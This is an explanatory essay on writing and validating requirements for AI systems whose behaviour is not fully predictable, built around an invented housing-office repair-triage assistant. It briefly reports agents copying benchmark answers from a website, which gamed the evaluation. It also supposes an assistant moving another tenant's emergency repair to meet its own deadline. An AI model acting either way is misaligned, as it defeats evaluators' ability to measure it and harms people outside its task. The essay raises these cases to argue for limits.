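# Writing requirements for AI systems whose behaviour is not fully predictable, and checking that they still serve the objectives

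## What objectives and requirements are, and the stages of an AI system's life

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, what it must do, and how people can tell whether it does it. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* recounts how a research community formed around the subject in the 1990s, after engineers had repeatedly traced late deliveries, overspent budgets and disappointed customers to poor requirements. The field's vocabulary comes from programs whose rules a person wrote line by line. Many AI systems instead learn much of their behaviour from data, so nobody can predict everything they will do. The vocabulary still fits these systems, but they worsen an existing problem, which is that a system can meet every requirement its owners wrote down and still fail to bring about what they wanted.

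An *objective* is the change in the world that an organisation wants the system to bring about. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), an international terminology standard usually cited as ISO/IEC 22989, defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have defined.

In an invented example, a city housing office receives 40,000 repair requests a year from its tenants. Of these, 2% (800, or a little over two a day) are emergencies, such as a burst pipe or a broken boiler in January. The office wants an assistant that runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The assistant would read each request, set its urgency, and either book a contractor or pass the case to staff. The objective is that every emergency gets a visit within 24 hours.

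A *requirement* is a condition that must hold once the system is in use, stated exactly enough for someone to judge whether it holds. People often use the word more loosely. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) lists seven things that commonly go by the name, including a maximum weight for the computer, a delivery date, and a rule that lift doors start to open within half a second after a passenger presses the button. Jackson reserves the word for conditions like the last one, which concern the world around the machine and which a customer could state without mentioning the machine. In the invented housing office, one such requirement is that whenever a request reports an emergency, someone visits the home within 24 hours of the request arriving. This is narrower than the objective, because a burst pipe that no tenant reports counts against the objective but does not violate the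 requirement.

A *specification* states what the system itself must do so that the requirements hold. The invented assistant deals only with incoming text and outgoing bookings and messages, so its specification can mention only those. In van Lamsweerde's example, the requirement is that a car's handbrake should release when the motor revs up. The specification is that a control variable takes the value "off" whenever another variable, fed by a sensor, has the value "up".

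*Domain assumptions* connect the variable to the actual brake. They are statements about the system's surroundings that the engineers take to be true whatever the system does. Jackson adds that the assumptions have to describe the surroundings as they will be after the system goes into use, because a new system changes people's habits. For example, tenants of the invented housing office may well learn that the word "flood" brings a contractor sooner than "drip". Van Lamsweerde separates assumptions about how people will act, which the organisation can back up with written procedures and training, from assumptions about how things are, which it can only check.

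### The satisfaction argument

Specification, domain assumptions and requirement fit together in what engineers call a satisfaction argument. Zave, who worked out the framework with Jackson, dates its mature form to their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". In the notation of Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, it reads:

D, S ⊨ R

Here D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. In plain words: in every situation in which the domain assumptions are true and the system does what its specification demands, the requirement holds as well. (Other writers put E or K for D, and ⊢ for ⊨. The idea is the same.)

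For the invented housing office the argument might run as follows, with times as invented as the office.

- **R.** Whenever a request reports an emergency, someone visits the home within 24 hours after the request arrives.
- **S.** Within 10 minutes after a request arrives, the assistant marks it as an emergency if its text describes one, and then either books the on-call contractor or passes the case to the duty officer.
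- **D1.** Tenants who report an emergency describe it in words from which a competent reader would recognise it.
- **D2.** The duty officer books the on-call contractor within two hours after receiving a case.
- **D3.** The on-call contractor visits the home within 20 hours after a booking.

Suppose a tenant reports an emergency. The text describes the emergency (D1), so the assistant marks it and acts within 10 minutes (S). On the slower path, the case goes to the duty officer, who books a contractor within two hours (D2), and the contractor arrives within another 20 hours (D3). The total is at most 22 hours and 10 minutes, so R holds.

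Every line is needed. Without D3, the assistant could read every message perfectly and still nobody would come. If the city has no contractor on duty between Friday evening and Monday morning, no assistant can satisfy R when a tenant reports a burst pipe on Friday night. The city needs to hire a contractor for weekends. Jackson makes the same point with a lift that should cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so the customer needs a different lift before any software can help.

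Unquestioned assumptions can do serious damage. Van Lamsweerde repeats Jackson's example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. The incident may have come from an assumption built into the braking logic, that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. This assumption fails on a film of water, where an aircraft can move without its wheels turning.

Satisfaction arguments can also build on one another. To show that meeting R achieves the objective, the invented housing office must also assume that every emergency reaches it as a request soon after the emergency starts. This is probably false, because some tenants are away when a pipe bursts and some will not use an online form. The weakest part of the argument connecting the assistant to its objective may therefore be an assumption about events outside the software, which no software test would check.

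When a system learns its behaviour, it is mainly the status of S that changes. Engineers can try to prove that a conventional program satisfies its specification. For a learned system, Bennaceur and colleagues write that S is often underspecified, and that the system may satisfy R under the assumptions its developers had in mind but violate it under others that are just as legitimate. Their example is an automated braking system whose failures in simulation included cases involving child pedestrians and bad weather. Suppose the invented assistant recognises 95% of emergencies. The argument then covers 760 of the 800 emergencies, and the office is relying on luck for the other 40. Van Lamsweerde concedes that such percentages make satisfaction arguments much more complicated and that engineers have little support for handling them.

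*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes building up evidence that a requirement is satisfied while the system runs, rather than settling the matter at design time. An AI agent acts, checks the result and refines its next step. This loop would replace static proof, which assumes a perfect specification and unchanging domain knowledge. It may suit tasks in which a wrong step can be put right, but not one in which a mistake can leave a flat under water for two days. An office that has to sign a contract also needs to know beforehand what it is relying on, so even an argument without proof is useful. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) points out that formal logic splits such an argument into parts that people can check, but can lose the explanation of why the parts support the requirement. Plain sentences like D1 to D3 keep that explanation, and the office can ask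 the duty officer and the contractor whether they are true.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* is checking that the system meets its stated requirements. *Validation* is checking that the system serves the objective, and therefore that its requirements do too. A system can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the invented housing office's contract had contained only one requirement, that at least 98% of requests carry the right urgency. An assistant that marked every request as routine would be right about 39,200 requests out of 40,000, exactly 98%. It would pass verification but miss all 800 emergencies. Validation would expose the failure because it includes checking when somebody arrived to deal with emergencies.

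Jackson described this sort of failure, where the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification, but the results may still be disastrous. He blames the requirements, because the engineers never identified the true ones, expressed them obscurely, or reasoned badly about the system's surroundings.

People who train models use "validation" in a different sense, which causes confusion in contracts. ISO/IEC 22989 defines validation data as data for comparing candidate models, and test data as data for assessing the final one. A supplier who reports good "validation results" may mean only that the chosen model beat the other candidates, which is not evidence that anyone's boiler was repaired.

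### The stages of the life cycle

ISO/IEC 22989 defines a life cycle as the evolution of a system from conception through retirement, and divides the life cycle of an AI system into eight stages. At *inception*, the invented housing office decides what it wants and whether an AI system is the way to get it. During *design and development*, a supplier chooses a language model, prepares data and connects the model to the booking software. *Verification and validation* come next, before any tenant depends on the result. At *deployment*, the assistant starts handling live requests. During *operation and monitoring*, it continues to handle them while staff watch how it performs, and *continuous validation* repeatedly tests it on what tenants now write. At *re-evaluation*, the office considers whether the assistant still suits its purpose and may send it back for further development. At *retirement*,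 the office takes it out of use and has to decide what happens to its data, models, records and users.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 5338:2023, describes the processes an organisation carries out during the life cycle. India adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). The technical processes are in clauses 6.4.1 to 6.4.17. Defining stakeholder needs (6.4.2) comes before defining system requirements (6.4.3). Verification (6.4.11) and validation (6.4.13) are separate processes here, although they share a stage in the terminology standard. Disposal (6.4.17) comes last.

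Although the stages are numbered, they can repeat, overlap or run backwards, for instance when the team returns to design after a failed test. Continuous validation also applies to a system that learns nothing new after release, because its inputs can still change. Other bodies divide the stages differently. The *AI system lifecycle* from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency has only three (discover, operate and retire). The number of stages matters little, provided that they continue to the end of the system's life.

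### What has to be settled at inception

In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the final decision whether to develop an AI system or a traditional one comes out of the inception stage, where the organisation takes requirements, risks, business needs and stakeholder needs into account. The organisation therefore sets its requirements before anyone has seen the system behave. A draft from that moment has to cover the system's whole life, allow for behaviour that nobody can predict, and go to several kinds of stakeholder for review. (A stakeholder is anyone who builds, pays for, uses, operates, regulates or is affected by the system.)

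Requirements need to cover the system's whole life largely because a customer has more bargaining power before it signs an agreement than when it retires the system. Different organisations can be responsible for different stages, and a supplier works to the requirements in its agreement. If the hypothetical housing office leaves retirement out of that agreement, it will have to ask for its tenants' records years later, when the supplier is about to lose it as a customer.

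Requirements need more care when a system's behaviour is unpredictable, because it is harder to fix anything early. ISO/IEC 5338 describes decisions by learned systems as probabilistic and sometimes wrong, and provides for requirements to evolve through prototypes and unforeseen situations. It treats the decision to update specifications and contracts to reflect the system's learned behaviour as new with AI. Such an update can be harmless. If the assistant turns out to need 15 minutes per request where the specification allows 10, the invented housing office can change the figure and R still holds, with time to spare. But if the office loosens the requirement itself whenever the assistant misses it, the assistant will always comply and the tenants will be no better off. So the draft should make clear from the beginning which statements may change with the evidence and which may change only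 if the office changes its mind about the objective.

Review is needed because no single person knows whether all the domain assumptions are true. Tenants and call handlers know how people describe a leak at two in the morning (D1), the duty officer knows how long a case sits in the queue (D2), and only the contractors know whether 20 hours is realistic in a cold week (D3). The stakeholder roles in ISO/IEC 22989 are at least as varied. They include providers, producers, customers, partners, relevant authorities and "AI subjects", who in the invented case would be the tenants.

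Getting such people to work together is hard. Martins, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning-Based AI Systems*, examined nine earlier reviews of the research and found that collaboration between stakeholders is one of the challenges still open. They also cite studies in which practitioners call requirements the most difficult phase of a machine-learning project. But they searched the databases in October 2023, so little of what they reviewed can concern assistants that run on language models.

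## Why unpredictable behaviour makes objectives hard to meet

In the satisfaction argument for the invented housing office, a contractor reaches the door within 22 hours and 10 minutes if the assistant meets its specification (S) and the assumptions about tenants, duty officer and contractor (D1 to D3) hold. Unpredictable behaviour can break this argument in at least seven ways. Chance variation between runs, sensitivity to wording, hidden differences between models with equal test scores, and a supplier replacing the model all make it doubtful that the assistant meets S. Drift and tenants who adapt to the assistant can make assumptions false. An agent that chooses its own steps can cause both problems.

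An office that mistakes one cause of unpredictable behaviour for another may choose a remedy that doesn't work. Running the assistant three times on every request helps if its answers vary by chance, but not if it misreads a request the same way every time.

### Chance variation between runs

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the software always takes the most probable piece, so the same input should give the same output every time.

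A language model often gives different answers to the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling at that moment. When two options for the next piece of text are nearly tied, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

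*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how far results vary for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, and set the temperature to zero wherever the supplier allowed it. One set of tasks, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. The second set, GAIA, has 165 questions that involve work such as browsing the web and reading files.

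For each task they calculated the *outcome consistency*, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. (Figures from the paper's preprint are too low. As Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains, a mistake in the formula gave every task without a unanimous result a score of zero.)

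GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, succeeded in 79.5% of its airline runs, with an average outcome consistency of 0.829, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The paper describes five runs per task, but these figures fit three runs per task (62 successes in 78 runs). If there were three, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others for 5 of the 26 tasks. On GAIA, the same model answered 62.8% correctly (Princeton's *Agent* page), and its outcome consistency was only 0.60 (Princeton's *Benchmark* page).

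Both figures may include variation that doesn't come from the model being tested. The simulated airline customer is also a language model and may phrase its replies differently each time, and websites can change between GAIA runs. But an organisation that wants to know whether a success will repeat has to account for variation from every source.

Suppose the invented assistant reads "water coming through the kitchen light" and marks it as an emergency four times out of five. S requires it to mark every such request, and a single successful test is little evidence that it will. S and R have both become statements about frequencies. The 1 hour and 50 minutes to spare in the argument would cover a slow assistant or a late duty officer, but not a request that the assistant files as routine, because then nobody is on the way.

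### Behaviour that is fixed but unknown

Now suppose the invented office removes the randomness. It runs one fixed copy of the model on its own computer, at temperature zero, and always does the arithmetic in the same order. The same text then always gets the same urgency. But neither the office nor the model's makers can predict the urgency of a text that nobody has tried. They don't know enough to do so, because the behaviour comes from a vast quantity of numbers adjusted in training, and people can't read a rule off them as they could from a program.

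Rerunning a test separates the tasks that a model always fails from those it fails only sometimes. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, succeeded in only 20.5% of its airline runs, yet its outcome consistency was 0.761, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. If each task was again run three times, at least 48 of the model's 62 failures were on tasks that it failed every time. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives 6 or 9 of its 16 failures. A majority vote over several runs might correct some of the other failures, but not those on tasks that the model always gets wrong.

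Consistent failures are easier to guard against. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if an agent fails on a fixed set of tasks that people can identify, its owners can investigate those tasks and put safeguards around them, which they can't do if the failures change from run to run. If the invented office knew that the assistant always misread requests about electrical faults, it would send them all to a person. But it would first have to test the assistant on such requests to find that out.

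### Sensitivity to wording

A language model may respond differently to two messages that mean the same thing. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, reword each task five times in the way people really type, with abbreviations, small typos and missing words, while keeping all the information. They then divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, and capped the result at 1. On the GAIA benchmark, the 15 agents' scores on this measure ranged from 0.66 to 1.00.

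On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 1.000. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2, scored 0.872, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a fall in accuracy from 60.3% to about 53%. Wording can still affect GPT-5.5, which scored 0.91 on GAIA. Even the airline score could hide some effects, because the ratio compares totals and stays at 1 if rewording makes the agent fail one task but pass another it had failed before. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks are more forgiving because they leave the agent few valid sequences of steps. On an open-ended question, a slightly different reading can start a different web search, and the error grows from there.

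In the invented housing office, one tenant writes "Our boiler has stopped working and we have a newborn baby." Another writes "no heating since last nite, baby here pls help". Any competent reader would see an emergency in both, so D1 holds for both tenants. If the assistant catches only the first, S has failed. An assistant that recognises 95% of emergencies may miss few of those reported by fluent writers but many of those reported by people who type in a hurry or in a second language. The objective covers *every* emergency, and the average doesn't show which tenants are left waiting.

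### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Developers usually judge a trained model on test data set aside from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on this kind of test. They show that this is a problem because those models can behave differently outside the test.

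Researchers trained the same image-recognition network 50 times on the same pictures, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. On the standard test, the 50 networks had nearly the same accuracy, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard test was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

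The fall in the average is unsurprising, since pixelated pictures are hard, but the spread is evidence of underspecification. If the training data had determined how to read such pictures, all 50 networks would have had roughly the same weakness. Instead, each network's starting numbers determined how it read them. These differences required no randomness after training, because each network is fixed once training ends.

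D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in language. They trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch, then trained each copy further in 20 different runs to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The researchers also gave the models sentences designed to test whether they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a model's guesses and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some models therefore relied on the stereotypes much more than others, a difference that could not be seen in their ordinary test scores.

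BERT is tiny by today's standards, so these numbers do not carry over to the models behind current assistants, but a buyer still faces the same difficulty. In the GAIA table on Princeton's site, one agent answered 33.2% of the questions correctly and another 34.4%. The first kept 73% of its accuracy with reworded questions and 62% when the researchers made some of the agents' tools fail. The second kept all of its accuracy in both tests. Someone who compared only the accuracy scores would have thought the two agents interchangeable, though they may be quite different products rather than two results of one training process.

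The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why more data can't fully close the gap. The data serve as a learned component's specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that the component behaves sensibly on inputs that fall between its examples.

Suppose two suppliers offer the invented housing office an assistant, and both recognise 95% of the emergencies among last year's requests. That score is evidence that S holds for requests like last year's. But one assistant may miss mainly gas leaks and the other mainly broken locks, and the office can't tell which from the score. Even a retrained version of the same product could miss a different 40 emergencies.

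### Drift and replacement of the model

Drift can make a system less accurate after it has been tested. The National Academies describe how a change in the mix of cases can raise the error rate even if the system itself stays the same. Training keeps the overall error rate low partly by accepting more mistakes on rare cases, so the error rate rises if those cases become common. Their example is a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital that treats mainly veterans or rural patients.

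Suppose that 700 of the invented housing office's 800 emergencies concern water or heating and 100 concern electrical faults. The assistant recognises 98% of the first group (686) and 74% of the second (74), which is 760 emergencies, or 95% of the total. The next winter, storms damage the wiring in one estate and electrical emergencies rise to 300. At the same rates, the assistant now recognises 686 + 222 = 908 of 1,000 emergencies, or 90.8%, and misses 92 instead of 40.

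Drift can also occur when the right answer changes but the messages stay the same. If the invented office decides that a broken boiler counts as an emergency only from October to April, an assistant that learned from the old decisions will keep treating July breakdowns as emergencies and sending contractors.

D1, D2 and D3 can all remain true throughout, but the office also assumed, without writing it down, that requests in use resemble those in the test and call for the same answers, and this is no longer true. That assumption belongs in the argument as D4, if only so that somebody has the job of noticing when it fails.

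The National Academies describe the mechanism but don't measure it. Rabanser and colleagues tested something related by altering the airline's database in ways that left its meaning intact, such as renaming fields and changing the format of times and dates. GPT-5.5 kept 91.9% of its accuracy, which fell from about 79.5% to 73%. This shows that changes like a new date format can make an agent less accurate. But because the testers made the changes suddenly and on purpose, the result doesn't show how quickly performance declines over months of ordinary use.

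A supplier can change the system even when requests stay the same. An organisation that uses a language model over the internet usually depends on the supplier to keep that model available. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that changes to models, instructions or interfaces can alter behaviour that the organisation had already accepted.

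GPT-5.5 came out about four months after GPT-5.2. On the airline tasks, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5% and outcome consistency from 0.795 to 0.829, but the share of runs without a rule violation fell from 94.9% to 93.6%. If there were 78 runs, that fall is a difference of one run and could easily be chance, but rule compliance still did not improve as accuracy did. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was no more reliable overall than its predecessor, according to Princeton's tracker.

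So a model can be better on average and still fail at tasks that the old one handled, and averages like these cannot show whether it does. If a replacement raised the invented assistant's recognition rate from 95% to 97%, the office would miss 24 emergencies instead of 40, but some of the 24 might be gas leaks that the old model always caught. The office would also have to collect the evidence for S again, because the existing evidence came from the old system.

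### People who adapt to the system

Jackson's warning that a new system changes people's habits applies especially to a system that learned from those habits. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks were a good clue in the training pictures because a doctor had already judged those lesions suspicious. But the network was meant to help doctors make that judgment, so once it was in use, the pictures might have no marks, and it would lack the evidence that had made it accurate.

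The invented housing office faces a milder version if tenants learn to write "flood" for a dripping tap. Suppose tenants exaggerate in 1% of the 39,200 routine requests. The on-call contractor then gets 392 extra jobs on top of 800 real emergencies, an increase of 49%. D3 (a visit within 20 hours of the booking) is then likely to fail for tenants who told the truth, even though the assistant has followed its specification in every case.

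D2 could change in a similar way. A duty officer who finds that most cases from the assistant can wait until morning may start leaving them until morning.

None of the experiments with agents could have detected this. Rabanser and colleagues list changes in user behaviour among the reasons an agent's operating conditions are hard to define, but their airline customers are simulated and start afresh on every run, so they can't learn which words get results the way real customers do. To find out how large the effect is, an office will have to study real use.

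### Agents that choose their own steps

A conventional booking program follows paths that its programmers wrote. An agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, and the number of possible paths soon becomes too large to list. With five possible actions at each step, there are nearly ten million possible ten-step paths.

Rabanser and colleagues compared the order of an agent's actions between runs by counting the actions one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into the other. A score of 1 means the sequences are identical. GPT-5.5 scored 0.815 on the airline tasks and 0.53 on the open-ended GAIA questions, where two attempts at the same question therefore differed on average by almost half the length of the longer sequence. Agents generally repeated the kinds of action they took more consistently than the order. Variation in order may be harmless when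 only the final answer counts, but it can change what happens to other people when actions along the way have consequences.

While checking their set-up, the same researchers were surprised to find many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website with a copy of the GAIA answers, as Princeton's tracker describes. The agent gave the right answer, as the task required, but the researchers' objective was to learn how well agents work things out, and they could not learn that from a copied answer. They have since blocked the common sites, which they could do because they had discovered the copying. A list of forbidden steps written beforehand would probably have omitted it.

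Suppose the invented assistant can edit the contractor's calendar. On a Friday evening it receives an emergency request, finds Saturday full, and makes room by moving another tenant's burst pipe to Monday. It has marked the new request and booked the contractor within 10 minutes, as S requires. But D3 is supposed to hold whatever the system does, and the assistant has made it false for the other tenant. S would therefore have to limit what the assistant may change as well as state what it must achieve. Engineers have comparatively little research to help them write such limits. Ge and colleagues sort the research into five stages of development, and requirements had the smallest share of the contributions.

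An instruction to pass anything unusual to staff would help only in part, because the assistant first has to notice that a case is unusual. The National Academies stress that systems in open surroundings meet new things even within the conditions their engineers designed them for, and that methods for detecting novelty are imperfect.

### Are ordinary software and human staff any different?

An experienced housing office manager might reply that none of this is new. The office already copes with ordinary programs that fail in ways their developers did not foresee, and with duty officers who misread messages at the end of a long shift.

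The reply is partly right about software. Nobody deduces everything a large program will do from its code, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that software reliability engineering began with counting defects. But people can work out more from a failure in an ordinary program than from one in a language model. If a booking program rejects flat numbers above 99, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and reason about what else it affects. When a language model misreads a message, there is no such line. The office can change the instructions or the supplier can retrain the model, but either change may affect other messages, so somebody has to test those again. The National Academies similarly conclude that engineers have to rely on testing for large vision models, because nobody knows how to state formally that there is a car in an image.

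Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet apply to agents, because there is no agreed notion of failure, no known pattern of demands and no firm limits on the operating conditions. The objection applies more strongly to an agent that browses the web than to the invented assistant, which reads one kind of message and has two permitted actions, so an office can make a system more predictable by limiting what it does.

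It is harder to tell how the assistant compares with staff, because none of these studies gave people the same repeated tests. There are still reasons to expect a difference. A blind spot in the assistant affects all 40,000 requests, whereas a duty officer's affects only the cases on that officer's shifts. The office can also train its staff and give them written procedures, and no outside supplier replaces them all overnight.

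People can also ring the tenant when they don't understand a message. An assistant could pass doubtful cases to a person if it could tell which ones were doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was in its result. They then calculated how often a successful run got a higher rating than a failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. For most of the 15 models, the ratings on these tasks were practically useless for telling right results from wrong ones. An office that used such ratings to decide which cases go to the duty officer would miss many of the wrong results.

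Before setting a standard for the assistant, the invented office could measure how consistently its own staff judge requests. It might give two duty officers the same 200 old requests, then repeat the exercise a month later in a different order. If the officers disagree with each other, or with their own earlier answers, on one request in ten, the present service is inconsistent, and the office's definition of an emergency may be too vague for anyone to apply. The office may still have good reason to hold the assistant to a higher standard than any one officer, because the assistant's mistakes would affect every tenant.

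## Deriving requirements from the objective

An organisation can derive its requirements by working downwards from the objective. It states the objective and the evidence that would show success, then asks whether the job needs a learned component. It splits the objective into smaller goals and assigns each one to the model, fixed code or people. It then lists what could prevent each goal from being met, states the conditions in which the goals have to hold, and chooses what to measure. In practice people return to earlier steps, because an obstacle discovered late often changes the goals.

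### The objective and the evidence for it

To apply the requirement "Every emergency gets a visit within 24 hours", the hypothetical housing office has to decide what counts as a visit and what counts as an emergency. A contractor might ring the bell after five hours and find nobody at home, or get in and not have the right valve. The office might decide that a visit counts only if the contractor gets in, and that the contractor's report settles afterwards whether the request really was an emergency.

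If the assistant files an emergency as routine, this evidence won't show the mistake until a contractor sees the request the following week. So the office needs a second source of evidence, such as a staff member who rereads a sample of the routine requests every day.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), find the goals above a given goal by asking why it matters, and the goals below it by asking how to achieve it. The invented office wants a visit within 24 hours so that water, cold or gas does not harm the tenant. A contractor who arrives without the right valve does not prevent that harm, so the office may want to count both how many emergencies got a visit and how many the first visit made safe.

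### Whether the job needs a learned component

A learned component brings in most of the uncertainty that the previous section described, so there should be a reason to have one. The invented office could instead put three questions on its web form ("Is water coming in now?", "Can you smell gas?" and "Are you without heating?") and have ordinary code mark a request as an emergency if the tenant answers yes to any of them. Anyone can read that rule, and it gives the same result every time. But it doesn't help tenants who send an email, and some people will falsely answer yes to jump the queue.

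Staff could also read every request. At three minutes each, 40,000 requests a year would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time job, although somebody would have to cover nights and weekends. If the office can't say what the assistant would do better than the form or the extra member of staff, it should not buy the assistant.

The answer can differ from one part of the job to another. Reading free text is hard with fixed rules, but choosing the on-call contractor from a rota is easy. If fixed code makes the bookings and has no permission to move existing ones, the assistant cannot postpone another tenant's burst-pipe repair to Monday.

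### Splitting the objective into goals

Van Lamsweerde and Letier work with KAOS, a method for building requirements from goals. An engineer splits a goal into subgoals which, if all of them hold, are enough for the goal to hold. There may be several ways to split it, and the engineer keeps the alternatives side by side until there is a reason to choose. The splitting stops when a single agent can take responsibility for each goal. ("Agent" in KAOS means any person, device or program that acts, and not only an AI agent.)

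The method has an optional formal notation. In it, the invented office's requirement R looks like this:

EmergencyReported(r) ⇒ ◊≤24h Visited(r)

The diamond means "at some time in the future", so the line means that whenever request r reports an emergency, someone visits within 24 hours. One way to split this goal is by milestones: someone or something recognises the emergency, someone books a contractor, and then the contractor arrives. Van Lamsweerde and Letier split an ambulance service's goal in the same way, into recording the incident, allocating an ambulance and mobilising it.

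Each goal's role in the satisfaction argument depends on who or what it is assigned to. A goal assigned to the software becomes part of the specification (van Lamsweerde and Letier call it a requirement), while one assigned to a tenant, duty officer or contractor becomes a domain assumption. Engineers generally cannot enforce domain assumptions, so assigning a goal to a person doesn't make it any more likely to hold.

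### Looking for obstacles

People who write a first draft tend to imagine that everything will work. Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, in *Generating obstacle conditions for requirements completeness*, trace many missing requirements to this habit. Obstacle analysis is meant to correct it. An *obstacle* is a condition that would prevent the achievement of a goal, and in van Lamsweerde and Letier's definition, O is an obstacle to the goal G if

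O, Dom ⊨ ¬G, and O is consistent with Dom,

where Dom stands for what the engineers know about the surroundings. In other words, if O happens then G fails, and O really can happen. The second condition saves people from planning for the impossible. If a device can never be starting up and running at the same moment, then "the alarm is off during start-up" is no obstacle to a goal about the running device.

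Van Lamsweerde and Letier advise looking for obstacles to the small goals that a single agent can carry out, and searching exhaustively where safety is at stake. They offer checklists for people who don't want to use formal logic. An agent that needs information may not get it, may get it too late, or may believe something false, perhaps because its information is out of date or it has confused two similar things. An agent that needs a resource may find it missing, late, broken or of the wrong kind. For the invented office, these checklists could give the following draft.

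| Goal | Given to | Obstacle | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request describes the emergency | Tenant | The message says only "kitchen problem, pls call" | Code sends the tenant three short questions |
| An emergency is marked within 10 minutes | Model | The model takes a gas leak for a cooker fault | Code sends every message that mentions gas to the duty officer |
| The on-call contractor gets the booking | Fixed code | The rota is out of date | Code alerts the duty officer if the contractor doesn't confirm |
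| A case passed to staff leads to a booking within two hours | Duty officer | The officer is dealing with another emergency | Code rings a second officer after an hour |
| The visit happens within 20 hours of the booking | Contractor | There are more bookings than the crews can handle | The specification limits false alarms |

A list of obstacles is complete if the goal is certain to hold whenever none of them occurs. Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with the assumption behind the Warsaw landing, that an aircraft moving along the runway has turning wheels. The assumption fails if the wheels are not out, if they are blocked, or if the aircraft is aquaplaning. This list is complete only if engineers also know that the wheels turn in every other case.

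Engineers can hope to know that about a wheel, but not about a language model. The office should therefore never treat its list of obstacles to the model's goal as complete, and should have a way to catch an emergency that the model misses for a reason nobody thought of. Testing will add obstacles to the list later.

### Dealing with obstacles

There are usually several ways to handle an obstacle. Van Lamsweerde and Letier take an example from the London ambulance service, whose computerised dispatch system failed twice in October and November 1992. A crew could read an order printed at the ambulance station for another crew and go to the incident in its place. The service could have added a goal that no ambulance leaves without an order of its own. It could have left the location off the printout and shown it only on a screen inside the assigned ambulance, which would be risky if the screens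 often broke down. Or it could have accepted the swap and had the crew report it to the radio operator, so that the system could at least keep track of where its ambulances were.

Engineers can also weaken the goal. This is reasonable if the original was unrealistic. For example, no rule can make an ambulance arrive if it breaks down on the way. But an organisation can remove any obstacle this way. If the invented office promises a visit within 24 hours "subject to contractor availability", it keeps its promise even when no contractor is available. Van Lamsweerde and Letier require engineers to carry the weaker wording through to every related goal, which at least lets the office see that its objective has become weaker too.

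To test their method, the researchers reconstructed the dispatch system's goals from the official inquiry report, derived obstacles to each goal, and compared the obstacles with what had gone wrong in 1992. The obstacles covered the problems that had occurred, along with many that had not. This is encouraging, but the researchers had the report to work from, and it is easier to foresee a failure after reading about it. In a fairer test, people who didn't know how the system had failed would apply the method.

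There is less evidence for learned systems. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) uses goal models to help non-experts work out what data a project needs. Its evaluation consists of two illustrative examples, and the method does not yet cover language models.

### Obstacle analysis for AI agents

In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) extend KAOS to AI agents. They worry that an agent can be confident, do its job as specified and still cause harm. In their example, a medical agent mistakes a harmless irregular heartbeat for cardiac arrest and gives the patient a high-voltage shock, because nothing made it consider calling a person instead.

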